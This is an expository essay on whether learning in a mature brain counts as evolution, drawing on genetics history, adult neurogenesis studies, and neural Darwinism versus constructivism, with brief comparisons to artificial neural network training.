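# Whether Learning in a Developed Brain Counts as Evolution, and What Follows for Artificial Minds

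## What genotype, phenotype, evolution and learning mean

Brains keep changing long after they have formed. Learning a language, a trade or an instrument leaves lasting changes in the connections between nerve cells, and those changes alter what a person can do. Some biologists, psychologists and computer scientists describe this as a kind of evolution. A few mean it literally, while others mean only that learning resembles Darwin's process in some respect. Their opponents hold that learning is development, the same process that built the brain. The dispute extends to artificial minds, which engineers can produce either by breeding populations of programs or by training a single one.

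If a violinist starts at six and practises until she is seventy, her brain changes throughout, but the DNA sequence she inherited stays the same apart from occasional mutations in her body cells. Nothing she learns goes into that sequence. Her neurons also rarely divide, setting aside how many new ones adults grow, so her brain contains no obvious population of reproducing things. *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023) names the non-replicating neuron as a challenge for applying evolutionary ideas to the brain. Is the change in her brain evolution, development or something else? Most of the terms used to argue about this come from plant breeding and genetics, and several have changed their meaning over time.

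### Johannsen's beans

The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen set out the distinction between genotype and phenotype in a 1909 textbook on heredity, although Peirson, in *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction*, traces the word "genotype" back to 1905. Johannsen's evidence came from barley and the common bean. Bean plants mostly fertilise themselves, so a breeder can start from one plant and raise a pure line, a series of generations whose members closely resemble each other. The alternative was mass selection, in which a breeder took the plants with the largest beans from a mixed field and bred from those. The next crop had slightly larger beans on average, but the average then fell back towards its old level as the plants mated at random.

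Johannsen measured the seeds in every generation and kept pedigrees. The plants fell into distinct lines, and a plant's line predicted the size of its seeds better than its mother's characteristics did. A large bean and a small bean from the same line therefore produce offspring of about the same average size. Whatever made one bean larger, perhaps better soil, was not passed on. But two beans of equal size from different lines can have offspring that differ in average size.

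Dietrich and DiMarco's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* (2026), reproduces a diagram of this result. A single curve for the mixed population sits below five smaller curves, one for each pure line, each with its own centre and spread. Anyone who measured only the mixed crop would see one type of bean with some scatter around it. Johannsen called that observable type the phenotype, by which he meant a statistical fact about a group, the value around which the measurements cluster. He called differences between lines genotypical when they came from what the plants had received through the gametes (egg and pollen cells). He also coined the word "gene" for whatever the gametes carried, and declined to guess what it was made of.

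Both terms have changed meaning over a century of genetics. In the present usage that Dietrich and DiMarco describe, a genotype is a type defined by a set of hereditary constituents. For an animal that reproduces sexually, these are mainly the DNA of the sperm and egg, and perhaps some of the chemical marks on that DNA. The genome is the physical material inside a particular organism, so two organisms with separate genomes can share a genotype. A phenotype is a set of characteristics, such as size and shape, metabolism or a pattern of movement, and an individual can now have one. Usage still varies. Their entry cites a survey of textbooks, dictionaries and articles that found seven meanings for "genotype" and five for "phenotype". Under the usual definitions, the violinist's brain wiring and her playing are both part of her phenotype, and practice does not change her genotype.

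Development is the process by which an organism with a given genotype acquires its phenotype in a given environment. The environment can have a large effect. In a 1948 experiment, Jens Clausen, David Keck and William Hiesey cut young *Achillea* plants into three pieces each and grew one piece from each plant at a low, a medium and a high elevation in the Sierra Nevada. The genotype that grew tallest at the low site was the shortest at the middle site and the second tallest at the high site. Biologists call the range of phenotypes that one genotype can produce across different environments its norm of reaction. Chance also affects development. A fly may have six bristles on its right side and eight on its left, even though both sides have the same genes.

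From cases like these, Dietrich and DiMarco conclude that an organism's DNA does not contain the information needed to specify the organism. Maynard Smith and Szathmary give genes a larger role in *Origins of Life*. They describe the egg as carrying instructions for making the adult, but grant that it also needs a suitable environment and structures that can interpret the instructions. Neither account specifies when development ends, so sixty years of violin practice could count as part of it.

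### Germ line and body

In the late nineteenth century, the German biologist August Weismann distinguished the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, from the soma, the rest of the body. He held that the germ line influences the body but the body does not influence the germ line, so a violinist's daughter is not born knowing the fingering her parent learned. Johannsen held a similar position, though he objected that Weismann speculated too freely about the material involved. Both men rejected what Johannsen called the transmission conception of heredity, on which parents pass their characteristics directly to their offspring. Darwin had held a version of it, in which the organs of the body continually modify the germinal material. On Johannsen's account, a mother and her offspring resemble each other because the same hereditary disposition is at work in both.

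Molecular biology later helped explain why the influence runs one way. Cells use DNA to make proteins, and the standard account allows no transfer of information from a protein back into DNA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication* attributes this to a loss of information, since one stretch of DNA can give rise to various proteins, depending on conditions, and the resulting protein does not preserve enough information to recover the DNA. A strengthened connection in the violinist's brain is even further removed from DNA than a protein is. For her daughter to inherit the connection through DNA, it would have to alter the DNA in an egg cell in just the way that would rebuild the same connection in a new brain.

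Acquired characters are occasionally inherited, which is why biologists say they are not *normally* heritable. Some chemical marks on DNA pass between generations. A butterfly that feeds and lays her eggs on a nasty-tasting plant passes the taste on to her young, though no gene carries it. The violinist can also give her daughter lessons, but what she teaches doesn't pass through the egg.

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" for anything, such as a gene, whose structure gives rise to copies, so that a change in it appears in later copies. On Dawkins's view, whole organisms are not replicators, partly because a change in an organism's body does not show up in its young. Zachar and Szathmáry (2010), in *A New Replicator*, use the word more broadly, for anything that multiplies by helping to produce more of its own kind. They accept that even a bird's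 nest then counts, as a replicator that depends on the bird. Dawkins's narrower sense is the useful one for learning, because the open question is whether anything in a brain passes its changes on to copies.

Things inside a body can still evolve. During an infection, immune cells called B cells mutate at a very high rate. Cells that recognise the invader multiply, and they bind to it better as the process continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on replication describes this reaction as having all the characteristics of a selection process, even though it takes place in body cells and the adaptations are lost when the organism dies. So the fact that learning dies with the learner shows only that learning is not part of the evolution of the human species. Deciding whether something evolves *within* the brain requires a different criterion.

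### What a unit of evolution needs

Most writers on this subject use a criterion from the British biologist John Maynard Smith. Fernando, Vasas and colleagues (2011) report in *Evolvable Neuronal Paths* that he defined a unit of evolution as any entity with multiplication, variation and heredity. Multiplication means that one entity can give rise to several. Variation means that the entities are not all alike. Heredity means that each kind of entity tends to produce more of its own kind. Heredity also has to fail occasionally, because those failures supply new variants. If some kinds then survive and multiply better than others, the population evolves by natural selection.

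Fire shows why evolution requires heredity as well as multiplication and variation. One flame can light another, and fires vary in size, shape and colour. But a fire's character depends on its fuel and oxygen at the time, not on whether a match or a cigarette lighter started it. A flame does not pass on its colour to the flames it lights, so a million years of fires would accumulate no improvements. Szathmáry, in *The evolution of replicators*, credits the fire example to a 1986 work by Maynard Smith.

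Mules are plainly alive but sterile, so Maynard Smith and Szathmary, who define life by multiplication, add a clause that also counts anything descended from entities that multiply. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, published in January 2026, puts mules in a class of organisms that work perfectly well as bodies but form no evolutionary lineage.

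A mature neuron is in much the same position as the mule, since it descends from cells that multiplied but does not normally multiply itself. If anything in the violinist's brain evolves in Maynard Smith's sense, it must be something other than whole neurons, perhaps a pattern of connections, a pattern of firing or a habit. Any such candidate needs heredity, which requires some means of copying. Maynard Smith and Szathmary point out that a mould will copy the surface of a statue but not the inside of an elephant. Elephants can still reproduce because their cells copy the genes, and each new elephant grows from those. A pattern in the brain would need some comparable way of being copied.

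### Three uses of "evolution"

Part of the disagreement is about what "evolution" means. In its loosest sense, the word means any gradual change, as when astronomers speak of the evolution of a star. Nobody denies that the violinist's brain evolves in this sense, but no interesting conclusion follows from it.

A second use covers change by selection, in which the make-up of a set changes because some members' properties help them last or grow while others do not. Zachar and Szathmáry define selection as a process that sorts entities according to their function, and they stress that it can act without multiplication. A sieve, for example, changes the average size of the gravel in it, though the stones don't reproduce. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* accepts that experiments now support the idea of selection among neurons and their connections during development. It describes this process,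 as theorists first proposed it, as a single round of variation and selection, even if the round lasts several years. One round can only pick the best of what was there at the start. Johannsen thought natural selection had the same limit in a mixed population of plants, where it could only sort the existing genotypes.

In the strict sense, evolution means evolution by natural selection. Unlike in the sieve, entities multiply, pass on their differences with some variation, and go through selection repeatedly. Those selected in one round supply the variants for the next, so small improvements can accumulate and produce things absent from the original stock.

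Fernando and colleagues separate the second use from the third in a table of search methods. One column lists methods whose candidates only compete, such as reinforcement learning and "neural Darwinism". Another lists those whose candidates also transmit information to one another, namely genetic evolution, the adaptive immune system and genetic algorithms. Fernando and colleagues concede that a broader definition of natural selection, which follows from George Price's equation, covers both columns. They also argue that the brain may contain units that meet the stricter definition. The distinction is clear and useful, but Eörs Szathmáry helped write this paper, *A New Replicator* and *Origins of Life*, so these sources agree partly because they come from one school of thought.

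### How brains and artificial networks learn

Learning is lasting change that results from experience or, in a machine, from data. Neurons signal to each other across junctions called synapses, and a synapse's strength is how strongly a signal from one cell affects the next. Experience alters these strengths. Under one much-studied rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens when it fires just after. Reward can adjust the size of the change through the chemical dopamine, as in a network that Fernando and colleagues simulated. Synapses also form and vanish throughout life. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* states that this takes several hours or days, while Fernando and colleagues cite findings that it takes minutes. As the violinist practices a passage, some connections among the cells that move her fingers and register the sound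 strengthen, others weaken or disappear, and the following week she plays the passage more easily.

An artificial neural network consists of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers, called weights. The usual training method is gradient descent. A program runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and calculates how that error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error: new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit of weight). Suppose a network has one weight, equal to 2, and multiplies its input by it. For an input of 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is 9, and it falls at a rate of 18 per unit of weight. With a step size of 0.01, the weight becomes 2.18, the output 6.54 and the squared error about 6.05. Training a large model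 repeats this for billions of weights over large amounts of text or images. The layout of connections usually stays fixed, unlike a brain's. Training also involves only one network, with no competitors or offspring, which is why Fernando and colleagues call gradient-climbing methods "solitary".

### Five views

Five views of the violinist's case have serious defenders. On the developmental view, practice changes an organism's phenotype but not its genotype, and "evolution" means change in populations over generations. Neural Darwinism, the theory of the biologist Gerald Edelman, holds that experience strengthens some groups of neurons from a varied initial stock at the expense of others. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* places this theory halfway between ordinary neural adaptation and a true evolutionary search, which would mean that brains select without evolving. A view from behavioural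 psychology holds that the violinist's behaviour evolves, since the consequences of her acts make some of them more frequent and others rarer over her lifetime. Darwinian neurodynamics is the hypothesis that patterns of neural activity multiply inside a single brain, with variation and selection, which would fully satisfy Maynard Smith's conditions. The fifth view is that learning and evolution follow equations of the same form, whatever the differences between neurons and genes.

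## The view that learning is development and not evolution

On the developmental view, the violinist's sixty years of practice continued the brain development that began in the womb. The best support for this view comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who distinguished two ways things can change over time.

### Transformation and variation

Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call a process transformational when a group changes because each of its members changes. One of their examples is the stars, which age as a group because each star passes through the same stages, becoming a red giant and then a white dwarf. Lamarck's theory of evolution was also transformational. In his theory, giraffes' necks grew longer because each giraffe stretched its own neck and passed on the result.

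Darwin proposed a variational process instead. The members of a population differ, and the proportions shift as some types persist and others disappear, so no individual has to change. A mixed field of Johannsen's beans could become mostly a large-seeded line without any plant changing the size of its seeds.

Levins and Lewontin class Freud's and Piaget's theories of mental development as transformational, because both describe a mind that passes through stages. Extending that classification to learning in general is a small step. A violinist who started at six plays better at seventy because she herself has changed, not because selection has sorted a population of violinists.

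In transformational theories, as Levins and Lewontin describe them, the stages come in a fixed order, forces inside the individual drive them, and the outside world does little more than start the process. Her violin lessons do not fit this picture, because a different teacher would have left her with a different technique, and she might have taken up the cello instead. But Levins and Lewontin reject this picture for the growth of bodies too. They describe an organism as the outcome of a history, from conception to death, in which genes, environment, chance and the organism itself all take part. The *Achillea* cuttings showed how much the place of growth can matter, and timing can matter too. In some strains of fruit fly, a heat shock alters the veins of the wing only if it comes during one particular four-hour period. If development depends this much on circumstance, learning does not need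 a category separate from it.

Timing matters in human brains as well. Surgeons occasionally remove almost a whole hemisphere of a child's cortex to treat Rasmussen's encephalitis, a disease that ruins one side of the brain and disrupts the other. Dowling reports in *The Great Brain Debate* (2004) that these children learn to speak again over some months, even after losing the left hemisphere with its language centres. Younger children recover faster and further, and nobody older than 15 has regained much. It's hard to say whether such a child is learning to talk or developing a new language area, but the developmental view doesn't require a choice because it treats learning as development.

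In an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry now by Dietrich and DiMarco, Lewontin described development as continuing until death. By that definition, what a person learns at seventy is as much a part of development as the growth of the cortex before birth.

### The argument from neurons that do not divide

The case against calling learning evolution has three premises:

1. Evolution happens to populations, and one brain is a single individual.
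2. A brain's neurons do not reproduce, so they do not form an evolving population inside it.
3. What a brain learns does not enter the egg or sperm, and it disappears when the body dies.

If these are true and nothing else in the brain reproduces, learning is change within one life and belongs to development.

Learned skills are not passed on through the germ line, but neither are the improvements that B cells evolve during an infection. B cells are also a problem for the premise about individuals. Levins and Lewontin write that they know of no variational historical process other than the evolution of living organisms, but the immune response looks like one, and it takes place inside a single patient. The patient is transformed from susceptible to immune because some of her cells have outbred others. The same change can therefore be transformational for a body and variational for its cells.

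The fact that the violinist is one individual doesn't settle what goes on inside her, so the argument that learning is development depends mostly on her neurons. A B cell that binds the invader well leaves daughter cells that also bind it well. But once a neuron has matured into its specific type, Dowling writes, it never divides again. It therefore has no daughter cells that could inherit a useful connection it has acquired.

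Adults might still gain new neurons from stem cells, the unspecialised cells whose descendants can become neurons. Neuroscientists have argued about this for decades.

### Dating neurons by nuclear fallout

Nuclear tests above ground roughly doubled the atmosphere's carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, between 1955 and 1963. The level then fell steadily as the oceans and living things absorbed the excess. Plants take carbon from the air, people eat the plants, and a cell builds some of that carbon into its new DNA when it divides. The DNA stays largely unchanged after the cell's last division, so its carbon-14 level matches that of the air in the year the cell formed, and a laboratory can use it to estimate that date.

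Bhardwaj, Curtis and colleagues (2006), in *The Age of Human Cerebral Cortex Neurons*, applied this method to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, using tissue from seven people autopsied in Stockholm. They separated neurons from other cells with an antibody that attaches to neurons' nuclei. In the two people born after the tests, the other cells had formed on average five and a half years after birth, while the neurons dated from about four months before it. The other five were born before the tests and provided a more sensitive check, because any neuron formed later would have carried extra carbon-14. Their neurons showed no sign of it. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that new, lasting neurons make up less than 1 per cent of the cortex's total by the age of 72, the age of their oldest subject.

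This method could miss a small supply of short-lived neurons, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also examined the brains of cancer patients who had received BrdU between four months and four years before they died. BrdU labels dividing cells by entering their DNA. None of the labelled cells in the cortex was a neuron, though the same patients had labelled neurons in the hippocampus, a deeper structure needed for forming new memories. The premise therefore holds up very well for the cortex. At seventy, the violinist still has the cortical neurons that took part in her first lesson, except those that have died.

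The result for the hippocampus was different. In *Dynamics of hippocampal neurogenesis in adult humans*, Spalding, Bergmann and colleagues (2013) dated hippocampal neurons from people aged 19 to 92 and found carbon-14 from years well after the subjects' births. The best-fitting model divided the neurons into a group that is never replaced and a group that renews itself, which made up about 35 per cent of the total (plausible range 12 to 63 per cent). Adults gained about 700 neurons a day, or 1.75 per cent of the renewing group each year, and the rate declined only modestly in old age. Neurons in the renewing group had a half-life of about seven years, a tenth of the half-life of those that are not replaced.

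### The dispute over new neurons in adults

Two research groups then looked for the young neurons directly and reached opposite conclusions within a month. *Human hippocampal neurogenesis drops sharply in children to undetectable levels in adults* (Sorrells, Paredes and colleagues, 2018) reports on 59 samples of hippocampus, stained for two proteins that occur together in young neurons. The team found about 1,600 such cells per square millimetre of the relevant layer at birth, 293 at one year, 12 at seven years, 2 at thirteen and none in adults. *Human Hippocampal Neurogenesis Persists throughout Aging* (Boldrini, Fulmore and colleagues, 2018) reports on whole hippocampi from 28 people aged 14 to 79, all free of psychiatric and neurological disease. Using the same two proteins, this team estimated 10,000 to 15,000 immature neurons per person, with no fall in old age.

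According to the news agency AFP (2018), the laboratory behind the negative result objected that Boldrini's cells had the wrong shape for young neurons. Boldrini replied that her team had used flash-frozen brains, and that chemically preserving the other group's samples may have hidden the new neurons.

Critics have also questioned the carbon dating. *Harnessing the stem cell potential in the human hippocampus to limit cognitive aging* (Mhatre and Moore, 2026) presents their objections and the replies. Old neurons might take up fresh carbon when they repair their DNA, and the antibody used to sort the cells might let some other cells through. The replies are that repair adds far too little carbon, and that the same procedure finds nothing unusual in the cortex. The second reply is persuasive because an error in the procedure should show up in both places. *Evidence for postnatal neurogenesis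 in the human amygdala* later reported that the method also detected neurons formed after birth in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, in five people aged 44 to 86.

More recent work measures which genes are active in individual cell nuclei. Dumitru, Paterlini and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of proliferating neural progenitors in the adult human hippocampus*, searched for the dividing cells from which new neurons would have to come. They trained a machine-learning program on such cells from young children, then used it to look for similar cells in adults. The method detected them in nine adults and found none in five, according to The Transmitter's *Machine learning spots neural progenitors in adult human brains*. Sorrells told the magazine that any new neurons adults form are probably too few to matter.

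Disouky, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *Human hippocampal neurogenesis in adulthood, ageing and Alzheimer's disease*, compared young adults with several groups of older people. According to Infobae's *El cerebro de un ‘superanciano’ genera más neuronas* (2026), they analysed nearly 356,000 nuclei and found that old people with exceptional memories had more immature neurons than other healthy old people. Scientific American's *‘Super agers’ with great memory have more young brain cells* cautions that the groups were small. *Transcriptional profiles of immature neurons* (2026) also found immature neurons in every group of aged donors it examined.

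Mhatre and Moore consider the existence of adult neurogenesis settled because several independent methods now support it. That seems right for the hippocampus, at least in some people. It is less certain how many of the new cells ever function. The neuroscientist Staci Bilbo points out in Wprost's *Mózg seniorów zaskakuje naukowców. Przełom w walce z chorobą Alzheimera?* that the young cells may die before they become functional.

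### What a new neuron inherits

The violinist's neurons do not reproduce, even if the highest estimates are correct and she gains 700 hippocampal neurons a day for life. Each new neuron descends from a stem cell, which took no part in storing what she learned. Spalding and colleagues caution that "turnover" means that the population exchanges neurons, and does not imply that a new neuron takes over the job of a lost one. Learning could be inherited through cells only if a neuron that had learned something gave rise to another neuron that carried the same thing.

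Songbirds are the hardest test because their neurons turn over much faster, and do so in the circuits that produce song. Dowling writes that adult birds replace about half of one type of neuron in the song system every six months. Many of the new neurons die within two or three weeks, and only about a third last more than a month. Those that don't connect to another cell die, and many new neurons disappear if something stops the bird from singing.

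New neurons in the bird's brain undergo selection, since their survival depends on their connections and on the bird's own behaviour. But the next batch comes from stem cells rather than from the surviving neurons, and the stem cells pass on none of the connections that helped earlier neurons survive.

This kind of turnover makes memories harder to preserve. When a neuron dies, whatever its connections stored is lost unless other cells also store it. Its replacement is not descended from it, so if the new neuron comes to help produce the same song, the surrounding circuit must have trained it. Counting new cells cannot settle whether such training could amount to copying, because that depends on patterns of activity.

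### Mutations and the Arc protein

Neurons do change genetically with age, even after they stop dividing. In 2018 Christopher Walsh's laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital sequenced the DNA of 161 single neurons from 15 people without brain disease, aged four months to 82 years, and nine people with inherited faults in DNA repair. Neurons gained single-letter mutations at a roughly constant rate as people aged. Later measurements put the rate at a little under twenty a year, so at seventy each of the violinist's neurons would carry more than a thousand mutations that she did not inherit, and no two neurons would carry the same set.

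That gives her brain plenty of variation but no inheritance of what she has learned. The mutations come from chemical damage and faulty repair, and nobody has found that practising a passage writes it into a neuron's DNA. Even if a mutation made a neuron work better, the neuron would have no descendants to inherit it. Mutations that arise while the fetal brain is growing, long before her first lesson, do pass to daughter cells, and researchers use them to work out which neurons share an ancestor.

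A protein called Arc comes closer to what the evolutionary view requires, because it moves genetic material from one neuron to another. Neurons make more Arc when they are active, and mice that lack the gene can form brief memories but not lasting ones. In 2018 Jason Shepherd's laboratory at the University of Utah, working with rodent neurons, and a group at the University of Massachusetts, working with fruit flies, found that Arc proteins assemble into hollow shells. These shells closely resemble capsids, the protein coats in which viruses carry their genes, because the Arc gene descends from a virus-like stretch of DNA that once copied itself around the genomes of early animals.

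Arc capsids enclose RNA, the working copy of a gene from which a cell makes protein. They leave the neuron wrapped in a piece of membrane and enter other cells. In the Utah experiments, neurons that received the RNA could make new Arc protein from it. In the flies, the capsids crossed from nerve to muscle.

A cell that receives instructions for making Arc might send out more of them, which would resemble multiplication, but those instructions would not specify which of the cell's thousands of synapses should grow stronger. The RNA that both groups followed most closely encodes Arc itself, and every neuron already has that gene. A delivery could change how much Arc the receiving cell makes, and so perhaps how readily its synapses change. To carry a fingering from one neuron to another, the capsids would have to differ according to what the sending neuron had learned. The receiving neuron would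 then have to rebuild the corresponding connections and send out capsids of the same kind. Neither group showed that any of this happens.

### Whether cells are the right units

The evidence on cells therefore favours the developmental view at every point. Opponents of that view can accept this evidence and reply that cells are the wrong things to count. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that changes in existing cells and their connections can account for much of the cortex's ability to change. If learning is stored in those changes, studying the birth and death of neurons does little to show whether anything learned can multiply.

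Even if neurons do not reproduce, it does not follow that nothing in a brain evolves, because the patterns stored in neurons might still evolve. In a computer, for example, a genetic algorithm copies, varies and selects candidate solutions to a problem over thousands of generations, although the chips that store those solutions never reproduce.

Lewontin's distinction leaves a second way to argue that learning is evolution. Levins and Lewontin describe variational change as a sorting in which some types persist and others vanish. Read literally, this description does not require anything to reproduce. A brain that keeps some synapses and loses others would then be changing variationally on the small scale, even while the person is transformed. To exclude this case, a defender of the developmental view has to hold that evolution requires heredity, as Maynard Smith did.

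That demand is reasonable, and it puts the burden of proof on those who say learning is evolution. A genetic algorithm has a line of code that copies candidates, but nobody has yet identified an equivalent in the violinist's brain. Such a mechanism would have to copy a learned pattern from one place to another accurately enough that a small quirk in the original also appeared in the copy and in any later copies made from it.

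## The view that brains select without evolving

In the 1970s, the French neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux and Gerald Edelman each proposed a theory that brains learn by selection without reproduction, and both compared this process with Darwin's natural selection. Critics have disputed whether brains learn mainly by selection and whether such selection should be called Darwinian.

### Changeux's surplus of synapses

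*Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson, 2012) traces Changeux's theory to the English physiologist J. Z. Young's earlier work on learning in octopuses and their relatives. Young supposed that an animal's synapses at first produce its behaviours at random. If an act succeeds, a signal strengthens the synapse that controls it and weakens or eliminates those that control contrary acts.

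Changeux and his colleagues applied a similar idea to the growing brain in 1973. Genes set the general layout of the nervous system, but nerve fibres within it branch and connect more widely than the adult will need. The new synapses are labile, meaning they can still become permanent or disappear. Activity in the network then stabilises some of them, and the rest degenerate. Changeux called this selective stabilisation. On this account, a child starting violin lessons already has the connections she needs for bowing, along with many that are useless for it, and practice determines which ones last.

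Changeux later extended the theory to thought in the adult brain. Groups of neurons spontaneously fire in many short-lived patterns, which he called pre-representations, and the brain stores the few that match sensory input. Changeux supposed that patterns recombine to produce new ones, but as Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012) point out in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, he did not explain how recombination would pass a useful property from one group to another. Without such a mechanism, the brain would be searching possible patterns at random, with some bias from reward. Fernando and his co-authors doubt that anyone could learn a language that way.

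### Edelman's neuronal groups

Edelman worked in immunology before he turned to the brain, and won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on the structure of antibodies. Immunologists had once thought that an invading substance moulds an antibody to fit itself. The theory that replaced this one holds that the body makes a huge variety of antibodies in advance, and that an invader causes the cells whose antibodies fit it to multiply. Edelman thought neuroscientists faced the same choice between instruction, as in the first theory, and selection, as in the second.

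Edelman chose selection partly because brains vary so much. In the recorded interview *The theory of neural Darwinism*, he compared brains to faces, which are broadly alike but differ in detail even between twins. He treated this variation, which an engineer would consider a fault in a machine, as the raw material for learning. He also argued that the world does not come to a newborn animal already divided into labelled objects, so its brain has no ready-made instructions to follow.

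In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) describes the unit of selection as a neuronal group, a collection of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Groups first form during development, as cells divide, move, stick together and die, and as their fibres extend and retract. No molecular code specifies each connection, so development produces a large stock of differently wired groups, called the primary repertoire. Several of these groups will respond to the same stimulus, some better than others.

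Experience then strengthens some populations of synapses and weakens others, mostly without changing the anatomy. This produces a secondary repertoire of groups that are more likely to respond when a similar stimulus returns. If several groups in the violinist's brain respond to the sound of her open A string, the one that responds best will have an advantage the next time she plays it.

Edelman's third mechanism, re-entrant signalling, coordinates groups in different parts of the brain. Separate areas of the visual cortex specialise in colour, motion and form, for example, and no master area seems to combine their results. Edelman proposed that areas like these continually exchange signals in parallel along fibres running in both directions. Connections strengthen between groups that are active at the same time, so the groups come to respond together to features of the same object. He distinguished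 re-entrant signalling from feedback, which corrects errors and has a defined input and output.

This selection needs a standard of success. In Web of Stories' *The idea of value*, Edelman explains that animals inherit "value systems". These are small sets of cells that respond to rewards or sudden events by releasing chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline widely through the brain. Natural selection among the violinist's ancestors therefore influences which changes her brain keeps.

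Edelman did not claim that the immune system and the brain work the same way. In a 1988 review in The New York Review of Books, Young praised him for warning neuroscientists against glib analogies with the details of either natural selection or immunity. The most important difference is that a successful neuronal group does not multiply, unlike an immune cell that fits an invader. Edelman acknowledged this, writing that natural selection works through differential reproduction, while selection by experience works through "differential amplification" of synapses.

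Edelman thought the theory's central prediction was that neuronal groups exist, and cited recordings from the visual cortex of cats as direct evidence. When a bar of light moved in front of a cat, neighbouring neurons fired in step at about 40 cycles a second, and they stopped doing so when the bar disappeared. Other recordings found matching rhythms in the two halves of the brain, which vanished when researchers cut the fibres joining the halves. These results show that neurons can act in groups, but not that groups compete or that experience preserves the better ones. Garson knows of no well-documented case of selection among neuronal groups, and notes that Edelman himself cited evidence about synapses to support the theory. The evidence for selection in the brain therefore comes mostly from single cells and synapses.

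### Evidence for overproduction and pruning

There is good evidence that brains select among whole neurons. According to Young's review, up to 70 per cent of nerve cells die during development. In chick embryos, more motor neurons survive if an experimenter grafts on an extra limb and fewer if one is removed, so survival depends on how much tissue there is to connect to. Cell death also removes mistakes. In one part of the chick's brain, a few neurons send their fibres to the wrong eye, and 80 to 90 per cent of these neurons die early in development.

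Neurons can also lose parts of themselves and survive. Luo and O'Leary (2005) describe the selective elimination of axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output), branches and synapses as a normal part of development.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on kittens in the 1960s are the best-known evidence that connections compete. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of cells in the visual cortex respond to either eye. When Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for the first few months, the vast majority of cells came to respond only to the open eye. The closed eye lost its connections because the other eye was active, not just because it was unused, since kittens raised in complete darkness kept about as many cells that responded to either eye as normal kittens did. Later work showed that fibres carrying signals from the closed eye become shorter and less branched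 within about a week. Fibres from the two eyes may compete for a growth-supporting chemical that the receiving cells produce in limited amounts, since adding more of it prevents the cortex from separating into the usual bands for each eye.

Counts of synapses are less consistent. In 1986 Pasko Rakic and colleagues measured the density of synapses in five regions of the rhesus monkey's cortex. In all five, density peaked between two and four months of age and then fell sharply, as one would expect from Changeux's theory. But in 1994 a larger study of the prefrontal cortex by the same laboratory found that density peaked at about two months, stayed high until puberty and then declined gradually until the age of 20. Young monkeys learn a great deal before puberty, and pruning could hardly explain that learning if there was no net loss of synapses in that period.

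The human evidence was weaker still when Quartz and Sejnowski reviewed it in *The neural basis of cognitive development* (1997). Psychologists relied heavily on a 1979 study by Peter Huttenlocher, who counted synapses in the frontal cortex of 21 people aged from newborn to 91. His sample included no children between one and five or between eight and fifteen, and his counts at one and eight years did not differ significantly. Later human studies found that synapse numbers peaked within the first three years and declined steadily until puberty, with some refinement afterwards. These findings restore part of the case for pruning, but they do not show that learning caused the decline.

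### Growth directed by activity

Dale Purves, Leonard White and David Riddle challenged the idea that brains develop by selection in a 1996 article that asked whether neural development is Darwinian. As Raevsky, Alexandrov and colleagues summarise the argument, neurites (the fibres that neurons send out), their branches and their synapses increase as the nervous system develops, whereas selectionists believe that the young nervous system contains more elements than the mature one. Purves and his co-authors concluded that the brain mainly constructs its circuits rather than selecting them from an initial excess.

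Quartz and Sejnowski made a similar case at greater length and called their position neural constructivism. Much of their evidence concerns dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its input. On a typical cell in a newborn's frontal cortex, the dendrites they describe total about 200 microns, or a fifth of a millimetre. They exceed 2,000 microns at six months, gain another 1,000 by the age of two and reach nearly 7,000 in the adult. Each micron of dendrite carries fewer synapses as the cell grows, but the dendrites lengthen so much that the cell gains synapses overall.

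Even the cat's visual system, the selectionists' favourite example, shows a good deal of growth. In the week when fibres from the two eyes begin to separate, the median number of branch points on a fibre rises from 34.5 to 96, and its total length from 7,538 to 12,848 microns. Some branches retract that week, but many more appear.

Growth alone would not refute Changeux, because it might follow a genetic timetable. Constructivists also need to show that activity causes and directs the growth. In one experiment, rats that learned difficult movements gained 25 per cent more synapses on certain cells of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. Rats that exercised on easy tasks grew extra blood vessels but no significant number of new synapses. The difference therefore came from learning rather than exertion.

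Other experiments suggest that activity influences where dendrites grow. When experimenters removed the eyes of newborn hamsters, cells in a part of the brain that normally handles vision redirected their dendrites towards fibres carrying signals from the skin. Most of the cells then stopped responding to vision, and many responded to touch. A selectionist could reply that the dendrites sprouted in every direction and lasted only where they found active fibres. The final shape of a cell can't rule that out, but the reply depends on growth that happened after the experience began.

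Rossi, in *Evolutionary Mechanisms and Neural Adaptation*, thinks that selection sets the number of neurons but construction produces most of the pattern of synapses, because new synapses greatly outnumber lost ones. Even at the junction between nerve and muscle, where several nerve fibres compete for each muscle fibre until only one is left, the remaining nerve fibre then expands and adds new contacts. Rossi also argues that selection stops by itself when the surplus runs out, whereas growth has to be restrained. The mature brain contains many molecules that inhibit growth, which he takes as a sign that construction is the main process. This argument works only against a theory in which overproduction happens just once.

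Selectionists say they never proposed a single burst of synapse growth. Cziko, in *Brain Evolution and Development*, quotes Changeux as writing that synapses proliferate "in successive waves from birth to puberty". If each wave adds 60 synapses to a cell and pruning then removes 40, the cell gains 20 per wave even though selection acts throughout. Sporns (1997), in *Deconstructing neural constructivism*, argues that constructivists overstate their claim and misunderstand how variation and selection work in the body. In his version of selectionism, variation comes from fibres that keep extending and retracting and from constantly changing firing patterns, as well as from an early surplus.

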